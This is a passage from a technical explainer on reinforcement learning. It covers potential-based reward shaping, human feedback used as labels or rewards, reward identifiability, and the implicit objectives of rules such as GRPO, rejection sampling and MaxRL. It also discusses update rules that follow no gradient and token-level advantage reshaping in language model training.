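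| s₂, up | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| s₂, down | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.50 |

The last two rows have different values but the same expected effect, because only differences within a state affect the on-policy update, and the two actions in s₂ still differ by 1 under both schemes. In s₁, the gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.9 under the reward but stayed at 0.5 under the labels, because the frozen labels don't reflect the improvement in s₂.

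Frozen labels therefore act like a reward with the discount set to zero, where each action gets credit only for its own number. The result is different if the developer uses the same four numbers as a reward with γ = 1. After the change, s₂ has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so "up" in s₁ has a Q of 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, compared with −0.25 for "down". The gap is 0.9, the same as under the original reward.

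Here the frozen labels only slow learning, since they still favour "up" in both states. In other cases they can lead to a different policy. Suppose choosing "down" in s₁ earns 0.7. At the 50/50 policy, reaching s₂ is worth only 0.5, so "up" in s₁ starts with a weight of −0.1. When training with the reward, that weight turns positive once the model chooses "up" in s₂ more than 70% of the time, and the best policy earns 1. Labels frozen at the start keep pushing the model towards "down" in s₁, which earns only 0.7.

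### Which other rewards give the same weights?

Several rewards can produce the same advantages at a given policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way to change a reward by assigning a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. (Φ must be zero once the episode has ended.) Q and V therefore both fall by Φ(s), and their difference, the advantage, stays the same.

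*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping is essentially the only way to change a reward without changing its advantages. If two rewards give the same advantages at some policy, with values V and V′, then shaping the first with Φ(s) = V(s) − V′(s) changes its values to V′. Its advantages stay the same, so its Q-values now match those of the second reward. Q-values determine the expected reward of each state-action pair, since r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], so the second reward is a shaped version of the first. The paper assumes a discount below 1, but the same steps work with γ = 1 if every episode ends.

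In the two-state task, the weights of ±0.25 and ±0.5 are the original reward shaped with potentials of 0.25 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂. This is why they worked as well as the original reward when used as a reward.

The proof is about advantages, not parameter updates. In a neural network, states share parameters, so two different sets of advantages can occasionally produce the same total update. A reward function may therefore reproduce the update from a set of weights even if it can't produce the weights themselves. The rewards of states that the policy never reaches also have no effect on the update.

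Ng and colleagues showed that shaping with a potential never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other added reward guarantees this without further knowledge of the task. A typical failure is that the agent learns to move in a loop to keep collecting the added reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. A potential prevents this because undiscounted shaping rewards must add up to zero around any cycle (Brown University course slides, 2024), so the cyclist would lose on the way back whatever it gained by approaching the goal.

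### Human feedback as a label or a reward

When a person watches a learner and grades each action, each grade is a number for one state-action pair. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls this evaluative feedback. The algorithm could use the grades as rewards, which it adds up over time, or as labels, which affect only the graded action.

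In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, argued for using them as labels. The usual method, reward shaping, turned "right" into a bonus and "wrong" into a penalty of the same size and added them to the task's own reward. Somebody had to choose the size by hand, and nothing ensured that the bonuses came from a potential. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, treats each answer as evidence about which action is best. If the teacher's answers are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "rights" than "wrongs", the probability that it is optimal is

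C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. When only one action per state can be optimal, the formula gives each action a probability proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. Advise multiplies this by the probability from an ordinary reinforcement learner. Before normalisation, each net "right" adds log(C/(1 − C)), or about 1.39 when C is 0.8, to the log-probability of that action in that state, and adds nothing to the log-probabilities of the actions that led there.

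Griffith and colleagues tested the methods on miniature versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human teacher. In the table, a score of 0 means the method did no better than a learner without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible reward.

| Feedback | Game | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action labelled, no errors | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Every action labelled, no errors | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.45 |
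| Half of actions labelled, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Half of actions labelled, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise won clearly with perfect feedback. With imperfect feedback, it won in Frogger, but the small difference in Pac-Man was within the variation between runs. The comparison somewhat favours Advise because it received the true value of C in each condition, while the bonus for reward shaping was tuned only for perfect feedback.

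In NIPS's published reviews of *Policy Shaping*, one referee disputed the distinction between labels and rewards, objecting that Griffith and colleagues "essentially convert the labels to values" by counting rights and wrongs. They replied that Δ is a value only in that it helps to estimate how likely an action is to be right, and that it never enters the reinforcement learner's calculation of long-term reward. The referee is right that labels can act as values, since at a fixed policy any numbers on individual actions match the advantages of some reward. But the distinction matters in a task with several steps, where Advise learns something different because it does not pass those numbers back to earlier states.

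### Feedback that depends on the learner

Another referee wondered how Advise would handle a trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Approaching the chain gets a reward early in training and none later, so no fixed reward for each state and action describes the trainer's behaviour.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that ordinary people also give feedback in this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it followed the same acceptable but indirect route in every group. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. On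 average, they rated the first step of the third round +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the advantage because both depend on how an action compares with the learner's current behaviour. A mediocre action has a positive advantage under a bad policy and a negative one under a good policy. The resemblance is imperfect, since a dog that always takes the acceptable route has an advantage of zero for its usual step, yet participants in that group gave the step the lowest average rating. They seem to have compared it partly with the dog's past behaviour and partly with the shortest path.

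Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly as a label weight, so its update is proportional to f∇log π(a|s). If the average feedback equals the action's Q-value minus any number that depends only on the state, the average update follows the policy gradient and the algorithm converges to a local optimum. In the two-state task, a trainer using COACH would have to raise the feedback in s₁ from ±0.25 to ±0.45 as the learner improved in s₂, a recalculation that an algorithm would otherwise do from the reward.

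MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot, comparing COACH with TAMER, an older method that learns to predict the feedback and then picks the action with the highest prediction. With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER failed at the two that involved combining simpler skills. In one test with TAMER, the trainer praised the robot many times for staying still near a ball, and then for driving towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer praised it once, but it then drove forward. The single piece of praise was weaker than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered the estimated value of staying still. COACH uses feedback as a weight, not as an estimate of value, so any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The robot's only trainer was a member of the research team,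 so the test shows how the two methods differ but provides little evidence of how well they work for other people.

### An algorithm that accepts three kinds of feedback

A trainer may not know whether an algorithm will treat feedback as a reward or as an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed E-COACH (episodic COACH), a variant of COACH that gives each piece of feedback to every action taken so far in the episode. It does this with an eligibility trace, a running sum of the gradients ∇log π from the start of the episode. E-COACH also multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ, a factor the original COACH lacks. Shah and colleagues describe a small task where ignoring this discount leads to the wrong choice whenever γ is below 0.6.

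They prove that E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback:

- With *reward feedback*, the trainer reports the immediate reward. Each action collects its own reward and all later ones, so its expected weight is its Q-value, as in REINFORCE.
- With *advantage feedback*, the trainer reports the action's advantage under the current policy. Each action again collects all later feedback, but later advantages average zero in every state, so only the action's own advantage remains.
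- With *policy feedback*, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 when the action matches it and 0 otherwise. The learner collects the most feedback by matching the target at every step.

The proof for advantage feedback, like the construction of a reward from weights, relies on the fact that numbers that average zero in every state add no future value. E-COACH can therefore pass advantages back to earlier actions without counting anything twice. In these results, "converges" means that the algorithm reaches a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof for policy feedback also assumes that the algorithm gets close to the best policy for the feedback.

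Shah and colleagues compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates long-term value from rewards, on a 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback because it uses only the immediate reward. In the two-state task, it would receive 0 for both actions in s₁ and so have no basis for choosing "up".

The result for policy feedback can fail in tasks that end. The proof gives the target policy a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that the feedback never stops. Suppose a corridor has two squares before a goal, the target policy always walks forward, and the episode ends at the goal. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A learner that keeps stepping back and forth between the two squares gets 1 for every forward step and 0 for every backward step, which adds up to 1/(1 −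 0.81) ≈ 5.3. Pacing earns more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62.

The trainer can fix this by giving 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The target policy then earns 0, and any departure from it earns less. The two schemes differ by a constant, so they have the same expected effect when used as on-policy label weights. When used as rewards, however, the original scheme favours pacing, while the new one favours finishing.

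### Using the optimal advantage as a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that this kind of confusion is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of behaviours and developers fit a reward function to their choices. Developers usually assume that people prefer the behaviour that collected more reward, but Knox and colleagues think people more often judge how good the decisions were. For example, if every step gives a reward of −1, two steps away from a goal and two steps towards it both total −2, but most people would prefer the steps towards the goal.

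They measure the quality of a decision by its *optimal advantage*, A*, which is the advantage under the best policy. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. They argue that developers who believe they have fitted a reward have fitted an estimate of A*, and then train a model to maximise the sum of that estimate.

With the exact A*, the mistake does no harm. If the highest reward available in every state is zero, no policy can total more than zero, and a policy that always picks a zero-reward action reaches that maximum. The best policies under A* are therefore the original best policies, whatever the discount. In the two-state task, A* is 0 for "up" and −1 for "down" in both states, and these four labels identify the right policy without ever being updated. Labels frozen at the 50/50 policy don't do this in the version where stopping early earns 0.7. In that version, A* is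 0 for "up" and −0.3 for "down" in s₁, so "up" has the higher label from the beginning.

A* is also the original reward shaped with a potential equal to each state's optimal value, which Ng and colleagues had identified as an especially helpful choice. Each step's reward reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the learner has little left to work out. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning learned faster from an estimate of A* than from the true reward.

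The estimate can favour the wrong policy because its overall level is arbitrary. When two behaviours have the same number of steps, adding 1 to every step's score raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Fitting preferences therefore doesn't ensure that the best action in each state scores zero. If some loop has a positive total, the best policy under the estimate goes round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, it ends the episode, even when the right behaviour is to carry on.

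Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 grid tasks. They compared maximising the total of the estimated A* with choosing the highest-scoring action in each state, which is safe from the problem. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs. The sign of the best loop correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them, and in the other two both approaches were nearly optimal. The difference disappeared when they subtracted each state's highest score, so that the maximum was exactly zero. They don't recommend this subtraction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people were judging by reward after all. Instead, they suggest including comparisons that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for the extra steps. This moved the maximum scores closer to zero, but not all the way.

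Developers typically train chat models to write the highest-scoring reply to each message, ignoring the reward for later replies in the conversation. This sets the discount between turns to zero, even if the discount between the tokens of a single reply is 1. Knox and colleagues point out that developers give no reason for this choice and that it would be a mistake if the scores were true rewards. One explanation the analysis suggests is that the scores are optimal advantages, in which case choosing the highest one is correct for any discount. This would require raters to judge how well a reply serves the rest of the conversation. A program that followed Knox and colleagues' own model generated the preferences in these grid experiments, so the results don't show whether human raters of chat replies do this.

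### How much does a policy reveal about its reward?

Skalse and colleagues ask how far different kinds of information can narrow down an unknown reward, even with unlimited data. Some of their results for a fixed environment follow.

| What is known | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Q-values of a given policy | All with the same expected reward for each state-action pair |
| Advantages of a given policy | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
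| A policy that picks better actions more often, by a known softmax rule | The same as for advantages |
| All optimal policies | All with the same best actions in every state |

The last class is much larger than the others. It contains both rewards for the prime-number task, which gave a special-cased program 0.9 and 0 respectively, even though they initially move that program's probability in opposite directions.

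Rewards that are equivalent in the first row of the table can become different if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so both produce the same Q-values, advantages and updates. If the action later always leads to Y, the first reward still gives 1 but the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's behaviour changes, rewards that were indistinguishable before can assign almost any value to an action. This can happen when a language model calls a tool whose results vary, but not with the model's own tokens, because each token fully determines the next text.

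Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this work to the case where the observer is also wrong about how the agent chooses its actions. They note that the ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour, but a great deal to someone who wants to know the agent's preferences.

### What rewards on states and actions cannot express

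A reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same however the model reached that state. A developer might want to give a coding agent's decision to submit its work a weight of +1 if it has run the tests and −1 if it has not. If the state contains only the current code, the same state-action pair needs both weights. For any one policy, a reward equal to their average gives the same expected update. If the agent has run the tests in 60% of cases, that average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If the share rises to 90%, the average becomes +0.8, so no fixed reward on these states matches the weights throughout training. Adding the test history to the state solves the problem. A language model's state is normally all the text so far, so it already includes this history unless the developer cuts older text from the context.

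Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, even when the state is complete, a reward function that ignores history (a Markov reward) cannot always single out a chosen set of acceptable policies. Suppose an agent faces two situations, each with a safe and a risky action, and a developer will accept one risk but not two. Three of the four possible policies are then acceptable. For all three to be equally good, the risky action must earn as much as the safe one in both situations. But then the fourth policy, which takes both risks, is optimal too.

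A suitable reward does exist in this case if the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one. The developer can give a reward of 1 for each safe action and 0 for each risky one. The acceptable policies then total 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one totals 0. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determine that none exists.

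Sometimes even the looser standard is impossible to meet. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two states and two actions, A and B, in which the policies that choose different actions in the two states should rank above those that choose the same action in both. Suppose a newsletter alternates between morning and evening editions, each of which can lead with sport or politics, and the editor wants the two to differ. The two varied policies together contain the same four choices as the two repetitive ones, so a reward that scores each edition separately gives both pairs the same total. The varied policies therefore cannot both score higher than the repetitive ones. A reward that also depends on the previous edition can express the editor's preference.

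Weights that change with the policy can express it too, without any memory. Let p be the probability that the morning edition leads with sport and q the probability that the evening edition does. The chance that they differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Training increases it if sport in the morning gets a weight of 1 − q and politics a weight of q, with the evening weights set in the same way from p. When q is 0.3, the morning weights are 0.7 for sport and 0.3 for politics, so training makes sport more likely in the morning. When q is 0.8, they are 0.2 and 0.8, and training makes politics more likely. At each moment, some reward on single editions would produce the same update, but that reward has to switch from scoring sport higher in the morning to scoring politics higher as q rises past one half. The weights still follow the gradient of a single function throughout training.

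## What does a rule for editing weights maximise over a whole training run?

Like the newsletter's weights, the weights in most reinforcement learning rules for language models change as the model improves. If every response is either right or wrong, and the weights depend only on how often the model succeeds at the prompt, the rule always has an objective. The rule may have no objective if rewards are graded or if different tokens get different weights.

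### From weights to an objective

Take one prompt x, and let ρ be the policy's success rate on it, the total probability of all correct responses. By the log-derivative identity,

∇ρ = Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), summed over the correct responses y

This sum is ρ times the average of ∇log π over correct responses, so that average is ∇ρ/ρ. The same sum over all responses is zero by the baseline argument, so the wrong responses contribute −∇ρ and their average is −∇ρ/(1 − ρ).

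Suppose a rule adds ω₊(ρ) times the average for correct responses and subtracts ω₋(ρ) times the average for wrong ones. Its expected update is

[ω₊(ρ)/ρ + ω₋(ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ∇ρ

The bracket depends on a single number, so it is the slope of some function F, which we can find by integrating. Writing u for any success rate between 0 and 1,

F′(u) = ω₊(u)/u + ω₋(u)/(1 − u)

By the chain rule, the update is ∇F(ρ). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) prove this in the limit of many samples per prompt in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Davis and Recht (2025) independently found the same correspondence in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Over a whole dataset, the rule performs gradient ascent on the average of F(ρ) across prompts.

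The formula is simpler in terms of label weights. If each correct response has weight w₊ and each wrong one has weight w₋, then ω₊ is ρw₊ and ω₋ is −(1 − ρ)w₋, so

F′(ρ) = w₊ − w₋

The slope of the objective is the gap between the two weights. Adding a constant to both changes nothing, as with any baseline.

### The objectives of four common rules

REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. The gap is always 1, so F is ρ itself.

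Rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and averages the gradient over the correct ones, which gives each correct response a weight of 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of a correct response. Since 1/ρ is the derivative of log ρ, rejection sampling maximises log ρ.

To compute its weights, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(ρ(1 − ρ)) for 0/1 rewards with success rate ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a correct response has a weight of +3 and a wrong one −0.33. At ρ = 0.9, the weights are +0.33 and −3. The gap between the two weights is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), and its integral over ρ is 2 arcsin √ρ.

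The fourth rule multiplies GRPO's weights by 1 − ρ to reduce the influence of easy prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call it skew-R and show that it maximises arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)). They interpret the first term as GRPO's objective, up to a factor of 2, and the second as a regulariser, a term that discourages fitting the training data too closely. The second term is largest when the model succeeds half the time, but the sum is highest at ρ = 1. Kimi 1.5's developers got the same effect by sampling prompts in proportion to 1 − ρ.

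| Rule | F(ρ) | Slope at ρ = 0.1 | Slope at ρ = 0.5 | Slope at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | ρ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log ρ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √ρ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Skew-R | arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

For a single prompt, all four rules move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. With many prompts, the slopes determine how much weight each prompt's improvement gets. Suppose a change to the parameters would raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 11% and lower it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. This change would raise the objective for rejection sampling and skew-R but lower it for REINFORCE and GRPO, because under those two rules the slope is at least as steep for the easy prompt, whose success rate changes by twice as much.

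The equivalence between REINFORCE and SFT on successes also depends on how the update is normalised. Dividing the whole batch's update by the total number of successes rescales it without changing its direction, but dividing each prompt's update by that prompt's own number of successes changes the objective from ρ to log ρ.

### Choosing the objective first

The derivation also works in reverse. A developer can choose F, estimate the success rate from a batch of responses as ρ̂, and give a response with reward r the weight

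F′(ρ̂) × (r − ρ̂)

Suppose the developer cares about pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. Then F(ρ) = 1 − (1 − ρ)⁴ and F′(ρ) = 4(1 − ρ)³. If two of eight responses are correct, ρ̂ is 0.25 and the slope is about 1.69, so correct responses get +1.27 and wrong ones get −0.42. At a success rate of 0.9, the slope is only 0.004, because at least one of four attempts almost always succeeds already.

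Estimating the slope from the same responses it multiplies introduces bias. Davis and Recht avoid much of this bias by setting the gap for each response from the success rate of the *other* responses in the batch. As the batch grows, the objective converges to the chosen F. If F is a polynomial whose degree is no higher than the number of responses, some set of weights makes the objective exactly F. Pass@4 is a polynomial of degree 4, so four responses are enough.

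*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from log ρ, which is what supervised learning would maximise if it could compute the probability of a correct answer directly. The logarithm has the expansion

log ρ = −Σ (1 − ρ)ᵏ/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − ρ)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient of log ρ is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE uses only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, averages ∇log π over the successful responses, as rejection sampling does, and the paper proves that N responses give exactly the first N terms in expectation. The practical version subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no successes, which leaves N − 1 terms. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective in MaxRL, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. *RL2ML* (2026) develops other objectives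 between ρ and log ρ that also correspond exactly to a finite number of responses.

The difference is largest when success is rare. ImageNet is a standard set of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. A classifier that starts by guessing among them has a success rate ρ of about 0.001, where the slope of log ρ is about 1,000 and the slope of ρ is 1. In the paper's ImageNet test, REINFORCE made almost no progress, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary supervised training.

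The paper also compares the methods on a small model trained to solve mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than REINFORCE with a baseline did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. On grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 50 passes over the same data, MaxRL started more slowly but overtook the other two after about 30 passes. With two Qwen3 models on four tests of harder mathematics, it matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the model before this training in seven of eight comparisons.

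Davis and Recht, however, see no reason to prefer any F over ρ itself. They compare the debate to arguing over which loss function is best for classification, where the answer depends on the task. In a small experiment, Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and found that rules targeting pass@k for higher k improved its results over many attempts but worsened them over few.

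### How far the claim holds

F(ρ) is generally not an expected reward, because an expected reward is an average over responses and so is linear in their probabilities, while log ρ and arcsin √ρ are not. GRPO's rule has a fixed objective, but no fixed reward on single responses expresses it. To reproduce GRPO's update with REINFORCE, a developer would have to reward a correct response with 3.3 at a success rate of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 3.3 again at 0.9.

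Rules with different objectives share an optimum only if F is increasing and the model can solve every prompt. Suppose two prompts need different answers but look identical to a model because the text that distinguishes them has fallen outside its context. The first makes up 60% of cases. If the model gives the first prompt's answer with probability p, its success rates are p and 1 − p. REINFORCE maximises 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), so it always gives the first answer. GRPO does too, because its F has the same slope at p and 1 − p, and the first prompt has more weight. Under log ρ the best p is 0.6, which is also what SFT would learn and what skew-R gives. Longer training would not remove these differences between the trained policies.

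If F does not always increase with the success rate ρ, the policy that maximises it can still fail some of the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding λ times the entropy of the outcome, −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), to GRPO's objective. A small λ leaves the optimum at ρ = 1. With λ = 2, the objective peaks at about ρ = 0.76, and just above that rate the rule gives wrong responses a higher weight than correct ones.

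With only a few responses per prompt, there is still an objective, but it can be far from the limiting curve. Because the responses are independent, Davis and Recht can average the gap between a right response's weight and a wrong one's over how many of the other responses succeed. This gives an exact objective for any number of responses. If GRPO samples two responses per prompt, their weights are +1 and −1 when one is right and one is wrong, and 0 when they agree. Being right instead of wrong raises a response's weight by 1 whether the other response is right or wrong, so GRPO with two responses maximises ρ, exactly as REINFORCE does. With eight responses, Davis and Recht's formula gives slopes of about 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3 at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, compared with 3.3, 2 and 3.3 in the table. At a success rate of 0.01, the slope is 2.6 instead of 10.

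Reusing old responses is a more serious problem. Many GRPO systems take several steps on each batch and clip the updates, ignoring further changes once a token's probability has moved far enough from its value at sampling. After the first step, the responses and their weights come from an earlier policy, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues say their formula is then only an approximation. The loss that GRPO software computes also doesn't measure the objective. At the policy that produced the batch, and without length normalisation or other penalties, this loss is always zero because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Its gradient is still nonzero, and following it increases 2 arcsin √ρ.

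### Rules that follow no gradient

The argument for F relied on there being only one independent probability. With three possible actions there are two, and a rule may not have an objective.

Suppose a rule gives action 1 a weight equal to the current probability of action 2, and gives the other actions a weight of 0. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected update is p₂∇p₁. With a softmax over three logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first two components of the update are

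U₁ = p₂ × p₁(1 − p₁)

U₂ = −p₂ × p₁p₂

If U were the gradient of a smooth function, U₁ and U₂ would be that function's derivatives with respect to z₁ and z₂. Then ∂U₁/∂z₂ would equal ∂U₂/∂z₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ∂U₁/∂z₂ is 0.0525 and ∂U₂/∂z₁ is 0.0225. In general they differ by p₁p₂p₃, which is never zero under a softmax, so no function has U as its gradient over any region.

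No function of the policy can track the rule's total gain, because the policy can return to where it started with a net gain. Raising p₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 while p₂ is 0.5 counts as a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Lowering p₂ to 0.1 while p₁ stays fixed counts for nothing. Returning p₁ to 0.2 then counts as a loss of only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and restoring p₂ to 0.5 counts for nothing, which leaves a net gain of 0.08. With only two actions, this kind of loop is impossible because p₂ is always 1 − p₁, and the rule increases p₁ − p₁²/2.

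GRPO itself fails the test once rewards have three levels, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. In the limit of many samples, its update is the gradient of the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. An average of 0.5 can come from responses that all score 0.5 or from an even mix of 0s and 1s, and the same improvement gets more weight when the spread is small. A policy can therefore gain by raising its average while the spread is small and lowering it again while the spread is large. *ODRPO* (2026) states that, in general, for rewards with K levels, the cross-derivatives must match for every pair among the K − 1 independent probabilities.

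Dividing by response length can have the same effect. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example with three outcomes where the update does not follow the gradient of any objective. It also shows that if the baseline is changed to an average reward that weights each response by the inverse of its length, the update always increases that average.

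A rule can give training a direction without being gradient ascent on any objective. The rule p₂∇p₁ raises p₁ at every step, and GRPO with graded rewards still raises the average reward for a single prompt. But the standard convergence guarantees don't apply to such a rule, and showing that it improves anything requires a separate argument.

### The discount that most algorithms leave out

When the aim is to maximise discounted return, the policy gradient should use the discount γ in two places. It should reduce the value of rewards that arrive long after an action, and it should multiply the weight of the action at step t by γᵗ, so that later actions count less. Most software omits the second discount, and Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

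Their counterexample has the same structure as the two-state task, where the only reward is 1 for choosing "up" in s₂, and the model reaches s₂ by choosing "up" in s₁. Let p and q be the probabilities of "up" in s₁ and s₂, each with its own logit. The common update changes the two logits by

U₁ = γ × p(1 − p)q

U₂ = p × q(1 − q)

The cross-derivatives are γp(1 − p)q(1 − q) and p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which are equal only when γ is 1. Multiplying U₂ by the missing factor of γ would make them equal.

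In this task the error is harmless because both logits still move in the right direction. The error is worse in Nota and Thomas's second example, where an agent makes two decisions and a single parameter controls the probability of choosing A in both. In the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to −100. The total reward is 99 for always choosing A and −99 for always choosing B.

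With γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards. The first decision pushes the parameter towards A by 2p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of A, and the second pushes it towards B by 4p(1 − p). The agent therefore learns always to choose B. This is the worst policy by either standard, because it has the lowest total reward and the lowest first reward, which is the only one the discounted objective counts when γ is 0. With the correct discounted gradient, the second decision would have had no effect and the agent would have learned to choose A. Nota and Thomas note that similar failures can occur with γ at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

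*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) reports that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library omitted the second discount. Only one of the original papers pointed this out, and two made false claims about which gradient they computed. The theorem doesn't fully cover every one of these algorithms, since some reuse old data or add other terms. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is usually what developers want to maximise. The omission makes no difference when γ is 1, as in most language model training.

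### Editing the advantages of single tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including filler words in a correct solution and valid steps in a wrong one. Two methods published in 2026 edit these advantages token by token and leave the reward unchanged.

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) score each token by how much the model's predicted answer changes when they replace that token with a blank. OAR-G, a version that takes less compute, adds small random noise to the token representations and uses gradients to estimate each token's influence. The method shrinks the advantages of low-scoring tokens and enlarges those of high-scoring ones, then rescales them so that their total over the response stays the same.

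Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics tests was 51.3 with GRPO, 53.7 with the blanking version and 53.2 with OAR-G. Random token weights gave 51.1, so uneven weights alone did not produce the gain. The results depended on the cutoff between low and high scores. On the MATH-500 test, OAR-G scored 78.1 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 74.2 with a cutoff of 0.7, compared with 75.8 for GRPO. When the method enlarged advantages but never shrank them, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3.

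*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) measures a token's influence more directly, using the gradient of the final answer's log-probability with respect to that token's input representation. Each token's weight multiplies the response's advantage. Weights are limited to between 0.5 and 5, and most are near 1. Across five models, GRAIL improved average accuracy over GRPO by 3.60 percentage points and pass@3 by 3.05. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for the two models used to compare the variants.

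| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| OAR-G | 57.39 | 55.75 |
| GRAIL on correct responses only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| GRAIL on all responses | 58.15 | 58.79 |
| GRAIL on wrong responses only | 58.86 | 62.04 |

The headline results for these models come from the last row, which is the best of three variants on the same tests. Applied to all responses, GRAIL improved the larger model by only about 1 point. Some of the tests are also small. The largest gain for Qwen3-8B, from 36.67% to 47.78% on the AIME 2024 competition, is 10 more correct answers out of 90 attempts.

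Neither paper derives an objective for its method. Li and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantage of an irrelevant token removes noise. This is correct if the token has no effect on the reward, because its expected contribution to the update is then already zero. Changing the weight of a token that does affect the reward changes the expected update. Pala and colleagues hold their weights constant while computing each gradient and conclude that the result is still a valid policy gradient. However, holding the weights constant during each step doesn't give the whole run an objective.

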